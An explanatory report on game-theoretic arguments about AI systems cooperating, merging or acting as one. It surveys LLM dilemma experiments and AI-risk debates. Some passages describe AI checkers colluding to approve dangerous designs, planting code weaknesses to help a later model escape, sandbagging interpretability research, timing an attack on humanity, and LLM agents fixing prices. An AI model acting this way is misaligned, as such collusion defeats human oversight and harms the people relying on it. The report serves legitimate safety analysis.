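# Would AI systems cooperate through supply chains, unions and governments of their own, and would one of them lead?

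## The question and the basic games behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, running code or making purchases. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI model that learns from text. Companies now run many agents at once, and the agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. Whether and how separate AI systems would come to act together is an open question, and most of the tools for thinking about it come from game theory, economics and the study of war.

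The question has three parts. The first is whether AI systems would cooperate through supply chains. If they ran the firms that mine, build, ship and compute, each would depend on what the others produce, which might give them a reason to keep on good terms. The second is whether they would form organisations of their own. They might bargain jointly over their work, as a trade union does, or set up a government that makes binding decisions for other AI systems and can enforce them. The third is whether many systems would follow the directions of one, and whether that one would be the most capable of them.

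In this report, coordination means that several agents fit their actions together, whether or not they share goals, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Cooperation is stricter, and means that agents act for their joint benefit even though at least one of them could gain in the short run by not doing so.

The question matters because many AI systems acting together have a power that none of them has alone. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of agents could combine or collude, and so acquire dangerous capabilities or goals that nobody could ascribe to any single member. They also complain that developers test their systems one at a time, so the group's behaviour remains unknown. Large groups are also cheap to create, because although training a leading model costs a vast sum, a developer can easily copy it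 and spread that cost over millions of instances.

One worry is that AI systems working together could overpower people. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems would need only enough collective decision-making to gather the power to compete with human states. Cooperation could also undermine the growing number of safety proposals that rely on several AI systems at once. If one system checks another's work, for instance, the check fails when the two side with each other. They might do so, according to the *Cooperation* page of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, because people take much longer than machines to return a favour, so an AI system may do better by trading favours with other AI systems.

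The power would also affect AI systems themselves, since an organised group could protect its members and punish outsiders. The same textbook page discusses an "AI Leviathan", an AI system strong enough to enforce rules on the others, as a possible way for humanity to restrain malicious ones. It adds that people could lose control of this enforcer.

### Who the AI systems are

A good deal of confusion comes from running together four different situations.

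In one, the AI systems are copies of a single model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that two LLM agents are the same decision-maker only if they share the underlying model, its quantization (how coarsely the software rounds the model's numbers), the surrounding software that directs the agent's steps, and the instructions in the prompt. Two instances of one model that serve different users are therefore not the same decision-maker, because their prompts differ. In the experiments in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies tended to do well when the same action suited both, and badly when each had to take a different role, since two copies that reason identically will choose the same one.

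A developer may also run several different models. Even if they share much of their training and are given the same goal, they can still behave differently. Hammond and colleagues showed this on a small scale with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialised models. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but it isn't clear that a more capable one would have done better, since both conventions work and the problem was that the models followed different ones.

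Models from rival developers have separate weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), but they can still behave alike. Kundu and colleagues collect findings that such models are remarkably similar in their creative output, their errors, their strategic choices and the attacks that work on them. Overlapping training data is one likely cause.

Agents that work for rival owners are a separate case because they serve different interests. One copy of a model may negotiate for the buyer and another for the seller. The two copies differ only in their instructions, but their goals conflict. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a prize that only one of two agents can win. Both want "the prize", so their goals look the same, but they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Anyone who claims that AI systems will cooperate because they are alike therefore has to specify whether they mean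 that the systems reason alike or that they rank outcomes alike.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents, A and B, each hold a block of computing time that suits the other's work better, so each block is worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other agent. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand its block over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The table gives A's payoff first.

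| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B hands over its block, A gets 3 by handing over its own and 4 by keeping it. If B keeps its block, A gets 0 by handing over its own and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by handing over their blocks.

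Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners that gave it its name. Only the order of the payoffs makes it a dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Defecting alone has the highest payoff (4 in the table), followed by joint cooperation (3), joint defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). The entry also notes that ordinary trade has this structure, so any market must either overcome the dilemma or avoid it. This matters for supply chains because being useful to each other is not enough to make two parties trade honestly.

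Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. John Nash pointed out, in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, that a game with no fixed last round is a different game. If each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, an agent that defects now gets 4 this round and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every round. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating does at least as well as defecting as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three.

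LLMs behave roughly as this theory predicts. *CoopEval* (2026) tested modern models against one another in several such dilemmas, and without an added mechanism to support cooperation, they all defected throughout. In the repeated game, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, across three providers. These results may not carry over to dilemmas that aren't presented as a known game, because so much has been written about this one that the models have almost certainly seen the textbook answer in training.

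The argument for defecting is less straightforward when A and B are copies. If A knows that B will choose exactly as A does, either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. It is under evidential decision theory, in which an agent considers what its choice is evidence for, but not under causal decision theory, in which it considers only what its choice causes.

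Suppose B is only partly like A and makes the same choice with probability *b*. Whether A does better by cooperating depends on *b* and on what B does the rest of the time. If B does the opposite, cooperating yields 3*b* on average and defecting yields *b* + 4(1 − *b*), so cooperating is better when *b* is above two thirds. If B defects the rest of the time, cooperating still yields 3*b* on average but defecting always yields 1, so *b* only has to be above one third.

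Kundu and colleagues tested this on nine LLMs by telling each how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected essentially every time in a single round. When they were given a score, six of them went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at somewhere between 60% and 80%. But OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most (70% of the time) at 80% and never at 100%. Some models responded even to scores that were random noise. So similarity can support cooperation, but how much depends on the model and what it has been told. Cooperation based on similarity also became very hard with more than two players, so it looks weakest in groups, which is the case that matters for unions and governments.

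Cooperation can also break down when a cooperative model is paired with one that defects. Models do not always defect as uniformly as they did in *CoopEval*. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated fully with their own copies and with one another. One small model, with 8 billion parameters, defected, and every pair that included it ended in mutual defection. The larger partner's disposition need not have changed, since defecting was the best reply to a defector.

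### The assurance game

Cooperation is easier than that in many joint actions. For example, ten agents might each choose whether to join an action, such as a refusal to work, that succeeds if at least six join. Those who join gain 3 if it succeeds and lose 2 if it fails, while those who stay out get 0 either way.

Let *p* be an agent's own estimate of the chance of success if it joins. Joining is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. The agent joins only if this is zero or more, which requires *p* to be at least 0.4.

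The game has two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, an agent that joined alone would lose 2, so all stay out. If all ten have joined, an agent that left would give up 3, so all stay in. The payoffs alone don't determine which outcome occurs. Game theorists also call this game the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each. The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats it as a problem of trust in *The Stag Hunt*. Agents have no incentive to cheat when the others cooperate, so only doubt about the others keeps an agent out.

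An agent's decision to join can depend heavily on how likely it thinks the others are to join. Suppose it needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If it thinks each of them has a 40% chance of joining, independently of the rest, the chance of getting five or more is only about 27%, and it stays out. If it thinks each has a 60% chance, the chance of getting enough is about 73%, and it joins. It switches from staying out to joining when its estimate for each agent is near 46%. A modest change in what agents expect of one another can therefore lead a population that was staying out to join, even if nobody's goals change.

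Exact copies avoid this difficulty, because an agent that is sure the other nine will decide as it does can join. For other agents, talking helps more than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. There, an agent wants its partner to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so its promise to cooperate proves little. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. An agent can lead in this way without force or special ability, as long as all the others are paying attention to it.

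The example favors joining by assuming that outsiders get nothing from success, but real unions often win terms that non-members enjoy too. Suppose instead that all ten agents gain 3 if the action succeeds, and only those who join risk losing 2. Joining then helps an agent only when exactly five others have joined, because with fewer the action still fails and with more it succeeds anyway. An agent that gives each of the others a 50% chance of joining would have joined the original action, but it stays out of this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem among voters.

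### The bargaining range

In the last game, two agents want the same thing and could fight over it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each side loses 10 by fighting, win or lose. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share of 50 or more. B will accept 30 or more, which leaves at most 70 for A. Both sides therefore do at least as well as they would by fighting if A gets between 50 and 70, and both do better if A's share is strictly inside that range. The range is 20 wide because a deal saves each side the 10 it would lose in a fight.

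The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. His puzzle was why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some deal should always suit both sides better. The result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, and both sides know that there is; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the prize is divisible. Fearon thought the last of these less restrictive than it looks, since parties can pay each other compensation or draw lots. (Mafia families, he notes, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.)

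Deals can still fail, and Fearon found two convincing reasons. The first is that the sides have private information and a motive to bluff. In the example with the prize of 100, suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while B believes its own chance is 60%. A then wants at least 70 and B at least 50, which adds up to 120, so no division can satisfy both. They could settle this by honestly disclosing what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. The second reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal is good for both sides now, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it won't.

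Goldstein applied the model to AI and humanity, assuming that war destroys part of the prize. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, each expects to get 40% of the original from fighting. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives each of them between 40% and 60%. He argues that such a bargain would be unusually hard to reach and keep, because nobody can measure the capabilities of AI systems well and those capabilities may grow quickly.

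Goldstein's argument sets a single AI side against humanity, and he says it holds whether that side is one powerful agent, a swarm of identical ones or a union of different ones. Applying the model between AI systems is a further step, because here the make-up of that side is in question. A "fight" between AI systems might be a cyberattack, a price war or a refusal to supply, and the losses might fall on the owners rather than the agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about each other, which could reduce some obstacles to a deal. AI systems would still have a motive to bluff wherever their goals conflict. Exact copies with a single shared goal have no prize to divide, so the model doesn't apply to them. It applies almost unchanged to agents of rival owners, though the real parties to the bargain may be the owners.

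## The view that AI systems would act as one

Some writers on AI risk expect advanced AI systems to cooperate so closely that people would in effect face a single agent, even if the systems came from rival companies and had different goals. This is a much stronger claim than that copies of one model would cooperate. It applies mainly to superintelligences, which are AI systems far more capable than people at nearly everything.

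Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, puts this view most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He thinks that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People couldn't join their agreements, he argues, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

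Yudkowsky also argues against safety plans that use one AI system to check another. Suppose a system that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machinery, and the developers ask a second system, which secretly wants to make paperclips, to look for dangers in the design. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. A checker that can verify this commitment gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky adds that systems of only human-level intelligence couldn't verify it. In a simpler version of his argument, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a capable enough checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

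Wei Dai, a computer engineer, reached a similar view by thinking about transaction costs. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he says AI systems will probably coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale, for example by merging into one system. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should worry less about the values of future robots than about whether the robots obey the law, since the law that kept peace among robots would also protect people's savings. Dai replies that systems able to merge wouldn't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on its protection. He adds that a system that lets people shut it down or alter it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so developers who keep such control may put their systems at a competitive disadvantage.

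The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, took a more cautious line in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes three routes to a single agent. One AI system might make a breakthrough and dominate its competitors before they catch up. Several systems might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. Or they might find a way to fuse their minds, to avoid what they would lose by competing. The Institute calls it "a hard call" whether one dominant system would emerge. But it argues that people would lose out even if many systems remained and respected one another's property, because those systems would not need to respect people's. It compares them to a farmer who takes a hen's eggs, whom nobody would consider a thief.

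The page defines a single AI as any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows. A million copies working towards one end therefore act as one more or less by definition. The claim that systems with different goals would also act as one is harder to establish.

### Copies and systems with similar goals

Copies have an advantage in working together because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem, which closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a small visible sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that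 you would take the box alone. Taking both corresponds to defecting. It always adds the small sum, but people who do it usually find the box empty.

Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He took it as a premise that the copies would coordinate against people, and asked what would happen then. He concluded that a balance of power between the companies and governments that own the systems would be little help, because the outcome would depend on the combined resources of the AI systems against those of humanity.

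Systems that aren't copies might still want similar things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems would feign good behaviour in training to gain power later. He expects a model's values to be closer to those of its successor, or of a rival laboratory's model trained in a similar way, than to any given person's. If an early model and a later one want the same state of the world, the early one could help the later one escape human control without any deal between them. But he allows that different training may shape AI motivations so strongly that they diverge more than human values do.

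### Programs that read each other's code

Agents with conflicting goals need some other reason to trust each other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how reading each other's code could provide one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

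The table applies this to the earlier example, in which two agents each hold a block of computing time that the other can use better. "Match" is the comparing program, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B: match | B: always defect | B: always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: match** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A: always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A: always cooperate** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

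If both hand in the matching program, both get 3. If B switches to any other program, the texts will differ, so A's program will defect and B will get 1 at best. B could gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator in the ordinary game, but here it would lose 2, because A's action depends on B's program. Neither agent has to care about the other, expect another round, or accept the argument about copies.

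The matching program also never does worse than "always defect" in this table, whatever program the other side hands in. Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides handing in "always defect" is still an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone.

A practical weakness is that the texts must be identical. If two programmers write the same rule with different spacing, both programs defect. One remedy is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches all proofs up to a set length and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit it, as long as the proof system never proves anything false. But it's not obvious what two copies of it would do, since each seems to need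 a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. From the code alone, one can prove that if S has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. Roughly, by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and both copies will find it if they search far enough.

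Another remedy is simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other in a chain that ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. If the probability is 5%, that takes 20 runs on average, and each program back up the chain then copies the cooperation. A program that always defected against this one would average 1.15 in the example above, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is again harder for groups than for pairs. With three players the simple version fails, because each run starts 1.9 new ones on average and the simulations multiply.

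Being able to read each other's code also doesn't determine how the agents share the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the example, that minimum is 1. Suppose both agents use the same program, which has A always hand over its block and B do so half the time, and which defects against any other program. A then averages 1.5 and B 3.5. This unequal deal is as stable as the equal one, since A would get at most 1 by breaking it.

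Real agents would rarely have complete access to each other's workings, so Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency, in which a program receives probabilities for which program the other side has submitted. The model is Tennenholtz's game if the probabilities always identify the right program, and the ordinary dilemma if they never depend on the other side's program. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that could last as an equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged from simulated evolution, in which programs with higher payoffs spread. The experiments used formal programs playing a small game, so they show how information could matter, but not how much one neural network can learn about another.

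### Merging

Two AI systems could also replace themselves with a single system, so that they would not have to keep trusting each other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this with the choice two companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and work without knowing what the other knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they continually have to make sure that managers and staff work for the owners' benefit.

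Dai argues that AI systems could also avoid the second kind of cost. Two systems would build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer their information and physical assets to it. Each would only have to verify during construction that the new system would pursue the agreed mix of goals. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI system is running. If he is right, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body that no rival can challenge.

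Suppose A and B have 10 units of some resource between them, and each values its share by the square root, so that extra units matter less the more it has. If A gets *x* units, the merged system maximises

*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(10 − *x*),

where *w* is the weight on A's goal. At the best division, moving a little more to A adds exactly as much weighted value as it takes from B. This gives

*x* / (10 − *x*) = (*w* / (1 − *w*))².

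With equal weights, the right-hand side is 1, and each goal gets 5 units. With weights of two thirds for A and one third for B, the right-hand side is 4, so A's goal gets 8 units and B's gets 2. The merged system will carry out either division without further dispute. But A prefers the second division and B prefers the first, so they still have to bargain over the weights before they merge.

A's and B's prospects without a merger limit the weights they would accept, but may not limit them much. Suppose a fight would destroy 2 of the 10 units, the winner would take the other 8, and A would have a 70% chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 0.7 × √8, or about 1.98, to A, the same as a certain 3.92 units. It would be worth about 0.85 to B, the same as a certain 0.72 units. Both would therefore prefer merging to fighting at any weight on A's goal between about 0.45 and 0.78, a range that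 includes equal weights and the two-to-one split.

The division that equal weights produce also depends on how each goal is scaled. If A described its goal as 2√*x* instead of √*x*, its preferences over shares and gambles would be the same, but equal weights would now give it 8 units. The parties therefore need to agree on a scale as well as on weights, and each gains by arguing for a scale that favours its own goal. If both valued every unit equally instead of by the square root, any weight above one half on A's goal would give A everything.

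Binding promises could help the parties reach a deal, but they could also prevent one. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, warns that they might use this ability to lock in incompatible demands. In the example, A might commit to refusing any merger that gives its goal a weight below 0.6, while B commits to refusing any that gives its own goal less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no merger can satisfy both, even though each would have accepted the other's demand if it hadn't already committed itself.

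According to Dai, minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt one combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. But he suggests that this process may stop when only two groups are left, because no one would remain to act as the third party.

### Whether one AI system can check another's promise

Nearly everything above depends on one AI system being able to verify what another will do. That's easy with Tennenholtz's program, because the condition for cooperating is written in its text. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights adjusted in training. The code that runs those weights can be the same for a model that keeps promises and one that breaks them.

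Carlsmith objects that, for present-day neural networks, the story of the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker assumes that the staple-maker can modify its own weights to contain the commitment. It also assumes that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) has advanced far enough for the paperclip-maker to check the commitment. It probably also assumes that the AI systems have hidden this progress from people, for example by deliberately performing badly at interpretability research. Carlsmith finds the first two assumptions especially strong for networks only somewhat more capable than people, though he grants that Yudkowsky usually has much more powerful systems in mind.

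*AGI Ruin* itself gives reasons to think the checking would be hard. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large networks, and that maps of a model's attention don't reveal whether it is planning to kill people. Researchers can now trace some behaviour to particular parts of a network. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* attributes cooperation in simple games to one such mechanism. But finding a mechanism that operates in a familiar game is much easier than showing that a model will keep an agreement in every situation, including those where breaking it would gain the model half the universe.

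Yudkowsky would reply that superintelligences could read systems that people can't. That may be true, but the systems they were reading would be more complex too. He also warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. The same problem could arise between AI systems, because one that benefits from passing an inspection has a reason to get good at passing it, whether or not it is trustworthy. The view therefore depends on inspection improving faster than concealment, and Yudkowsky's two points don't show that it would.

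Some checks don't require understanding a network. Two agents can compare their weight files and instructions for an exact match, as the matching program does, although each needs proof that the files it sees are the ones running. This could work for copies with the same instructions, which are the agents least likely to need it. An agent might instead run a copy of its partner in a test environment and watch what it does. But Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive whoever is watching, and the argument doesn't depend on the watcher being human. Handing over the weights would also let the other agent search them for weaknesses.

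The Institute suggests in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that if inspection proves hard, AI systems might redesign themselves to be easy for others to read, or two of them might oversee the construction of a third that both trust. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Dai similarly claims that a new system is easier to verify than an old one.

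If the third system is a neural network, though, both parties could watch its construction, confirm which data and training method went into it, and might still not know what goal it ended up with. *AGI Ruin* says there is no known way to make training aim a system's goals at particular things in the world. The two parties would need to do this for an exact mixture of their goals, which means solving much of AI alignment. Superintelligences might manage it, but until some system does, a merger is risky for both parties.

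The parties to a modest deal could avoid the problem by leaving enforcement to ordinary software. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. A simple case would be a short program that releases a payment on delivery. Such software could support a lot of trade, but it wouldn't work for an agreement to govern the world according to two sets of values, since nobody could write down in advance what the agreement required in each case.

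Sometimes an AI system cannot inspect its partner because the partner does not exist yet. Carlsmith considers a model that could plant a hidden weakness in some code, hoping that a later model would use it to escape human control and then share its power. By the time the later model could return the favour, it would already have what it needed and could refuse. Yudkowsky's solution is a decision theory under which the later model shares power because the earlier one helped only after predicting that it would. This works only if the prediction is accurate enough to depend on what the later model will actually do. The earlier model would have to make that prediction about a system with different goals, before anyone had trained that system.

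Carlsmith still thinks such coordination deserves serious attention, and that it would be a big problem for human control if it came easily. But he thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to assume both that these feats are possible and that uniting against people would be the obvious strategy for every AI system that matters. People would start out controlling most of the world's institutions, weapons and computers, so an AI system with modest prospects of its own might do better by siding with people. If AI systems get better at coordinating only gradually, as some critics expect, systems in that position could exist for some time before any system can make the deals Yudkowsky describes.

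## The view that AI systems would stay rivals

Other writers expect AI systems to be about as divided as people are. They accept that AI systems may one day coordinate far better than people, but don't expect this while people still run the world. Until then, they expect AI systems to compete, make deals and quarrel much as companies and states do.

### Coordination as a matter of degree

The central argument is that some AI systems will coordinate better than others and developers will improve this ability step by step, so there is no reason to expect a sudden jump to the point where any two systems can merge. Intelligence alone won't bring this ability, because much of the difficulty lies in passing on information and timing joint work without waste. Large human organisations struggle with this even when their members are clever and well-meaning. On this view, people will hand real power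 to AI systems when those systems coordinate only modestly better than people do. Near-perfect coordination would be a problem for later, when smarter minds could work on it.

History offers some support for this view, since wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and power among states are all very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. If power among AI systems followed a similar pattern, a system that tried to seize the world would have to defeat the others as well as people. This is weak evidence, though, because the parties are all people or groups of people, with broadly similar abilities, and power among biological species is far more unequal.

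The AI systems at work at any one time would vary, because rival developers train different models and companies adapt each model to different uses. Even exact copies of one model could have conflicting interests if each cares about what happens to itself. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what "me" refers to depends on who is speaking. It's unclear whether AI systems would have these preferences, and developers who want copies to work together have a reason to train models not to have them.

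Gradual improvement could still end with AI systems acting as one. The weakest part of the argument is the usual reply that people would see power becoming more concentrated and could pull back before the harm was great. People noticed the harms of climate change decades ago and have still found it hard to reduce them. A gradual change can also be quick. If AI systems went from slightly better than people to almost perfect within two years, passing through every level in between, people would still have little time to respond.

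### Goals that threaten each other

A harsher version of the view holds that AI systems with different goals would be enemies. A system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is as dangerous to a system that wants to fill it with pencils as it is to people. Even successive versions of one product could be enemies. If the developers change the goal from red paperclips to blue ones, the old version loses everything it wants when the new one replaces it. A secret alliance against people would also be hard to keep, since any member could win people's trust by informing on the others.

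A rough calculation shows how rivals could affect the timing of an attack. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of defeating humanity now, and this chance doubles each year until it reaches 100%. If it wins, it must then fight every other AI system, and each has an equal chance of winning. If there is one system at first and the number grows by half each year, the first system's chance of winning both fights peaks at about 6% after seven years and then falls. If the number triples each year, that chance falls from the start, so the system's best move is to attack at once, even though it has a 99% chance of failing. The systems that improve most slowly would therefore be the most likely to attack early, and people might see many failed attempts before a serious one.

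Two systems might instead agree to wait until they can defeat humanity together. Suppose this gives each a 50% chance of ending up in control. If one betrays the other first, its chance is 51% and the victim's is 10%. If both attack each other at once, each has a 20% chance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. But that result depends on betrayal having a one-point advantage over waiting. If betrayal gave 49% instead of 51%, each system would do best to wait as long as the other waited, and the dilemma would become an assurance game. An alliance would then be possible but fragile, because each system would have to be more than about 91% sure that the other would wait.

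A bigger weakness is the assumption that only one goal can win. The paperclip system and the pencil system could divide the universe between them. Fearon's bargaining model suggests that they would fight mainly if private information or a commitment problem prevented a deal. Either obstacle is quite possible, but the argument would then depend on it rather than on the systems' different goals.

### Capability without cooperation

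Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI systems won't learn to get along as they become more capable if developers keep building them as they do now. The paper calls a system solipsistic if its developers treat the world as if it doesn't react to the system. Developers typically train a system on fixed text and then with a fixed model of human preferences, and they score it on fixed tests. But once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to it.

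In the paper's opening example, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to secure more seats for its users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, even though each system has done its own job well.

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining. When developers adjust a system, the change in its real performance is the direct effect of the adjustment plus the effects of everyone else's reactions. Suppose an adjustment would raise performance by 5 if nobody reacted, but three rivals do react, and each reaction lowers it by 2. Performance then falls by 1 overall, even though a test without those reactions showed a gain of 5. This can happen only if the reactions are both harmful and large, and the mathematics doesn't show how often it does.

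Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict how others would react to it, because its release creates situations with no precedent in its training data and because other agents react to its predictions too. If two agents each try to model the other's model of them, both have to stop at some point. The paper compares this with financial markets, where decades of better models haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on the forecasts. This is a good argument that prediction has limits, but cooperation doesn't always need much prediction. For example, drivers can keep to one side of the road without predicting each other's every move.

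The paper also rejects the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. Competition can do so when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and punish cheats before the damage is too great. But AI systems often deal through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. In the experiments described earlier, LLMs usually defected in single-round games and leaned towards cooperation in repeated ones, which is consistent with the point about repeated meetings.

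Trivedi and colleagues, though, use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good outcomes and avoids bad ones. AI systems can work together very well and still fail by that standard. The paper cites experiments in which LLMs that set prices for competing sellers charged more than a competitive market would allow, though nobody had told them to collude. In others, LLM agents divided markets among themselves. The paper therefore gives much more reason to doubt that capable AI systems would be good for society than to think they would stay divided.

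### Competence and coordination in firms

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates capability from coordination in an economic model of firms. Imas, Koh and Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that their results are scenarios, not forecasts. Their main example begins with 14 people, each scored on coding, writing and coordination.

| Worker | Coding | Writing | Coordination | Number |
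|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 2 |

A firm's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score and average writing score. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score, so a coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5.

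If a firm has *m* workers with average coordination *k*, each worker produces

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*k* − 1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net cost of having more colleagues to coordinate with, which keeps rising with size as long as *k* is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1.

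The best size is 6 workers if *k* is 0.75, and 174 if *k* is 0.99. Competence doesn't affect the best size, because doubling everyone's skills doubles the output of a firm of any size. If *k* is above 1, there is no best size, because each worker produces more as the firm grows.

In the model, firms can run any number of copies of a single AI system at a fixed cost per copy. The copies share the same weaknesses, so adding more doesn't improve their average. Suppose the system scores 9 for coding and 3 for writing. It matches the human coders at coding and beats them at writing, and its competence is 4.5, compared with 1.8 for a coder or writer working alone. But a hundred copies also have a competence of 4.5, while a balanced team of coders and writers has 5. In firms of six with a coordination score of 0.75, people produce 13.8 each and copies produce 12.4. Imas and colleagues call this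 human advantage "mosaic intelligence".

The advantage comes from variety. A firm that combined this AI system with human writers could reach a competence of about 5.6, which would leave the coders without partners. Two AI systems with opposite strengths could also make up for each other's weaknesses, but the model allows only one kind of AI. Rival developers' systems would have a reason to work together if they differed in this way, but they would gain less if they made similar mistakes, as Kundu and colleagues' survey of the evidence suggests they do.

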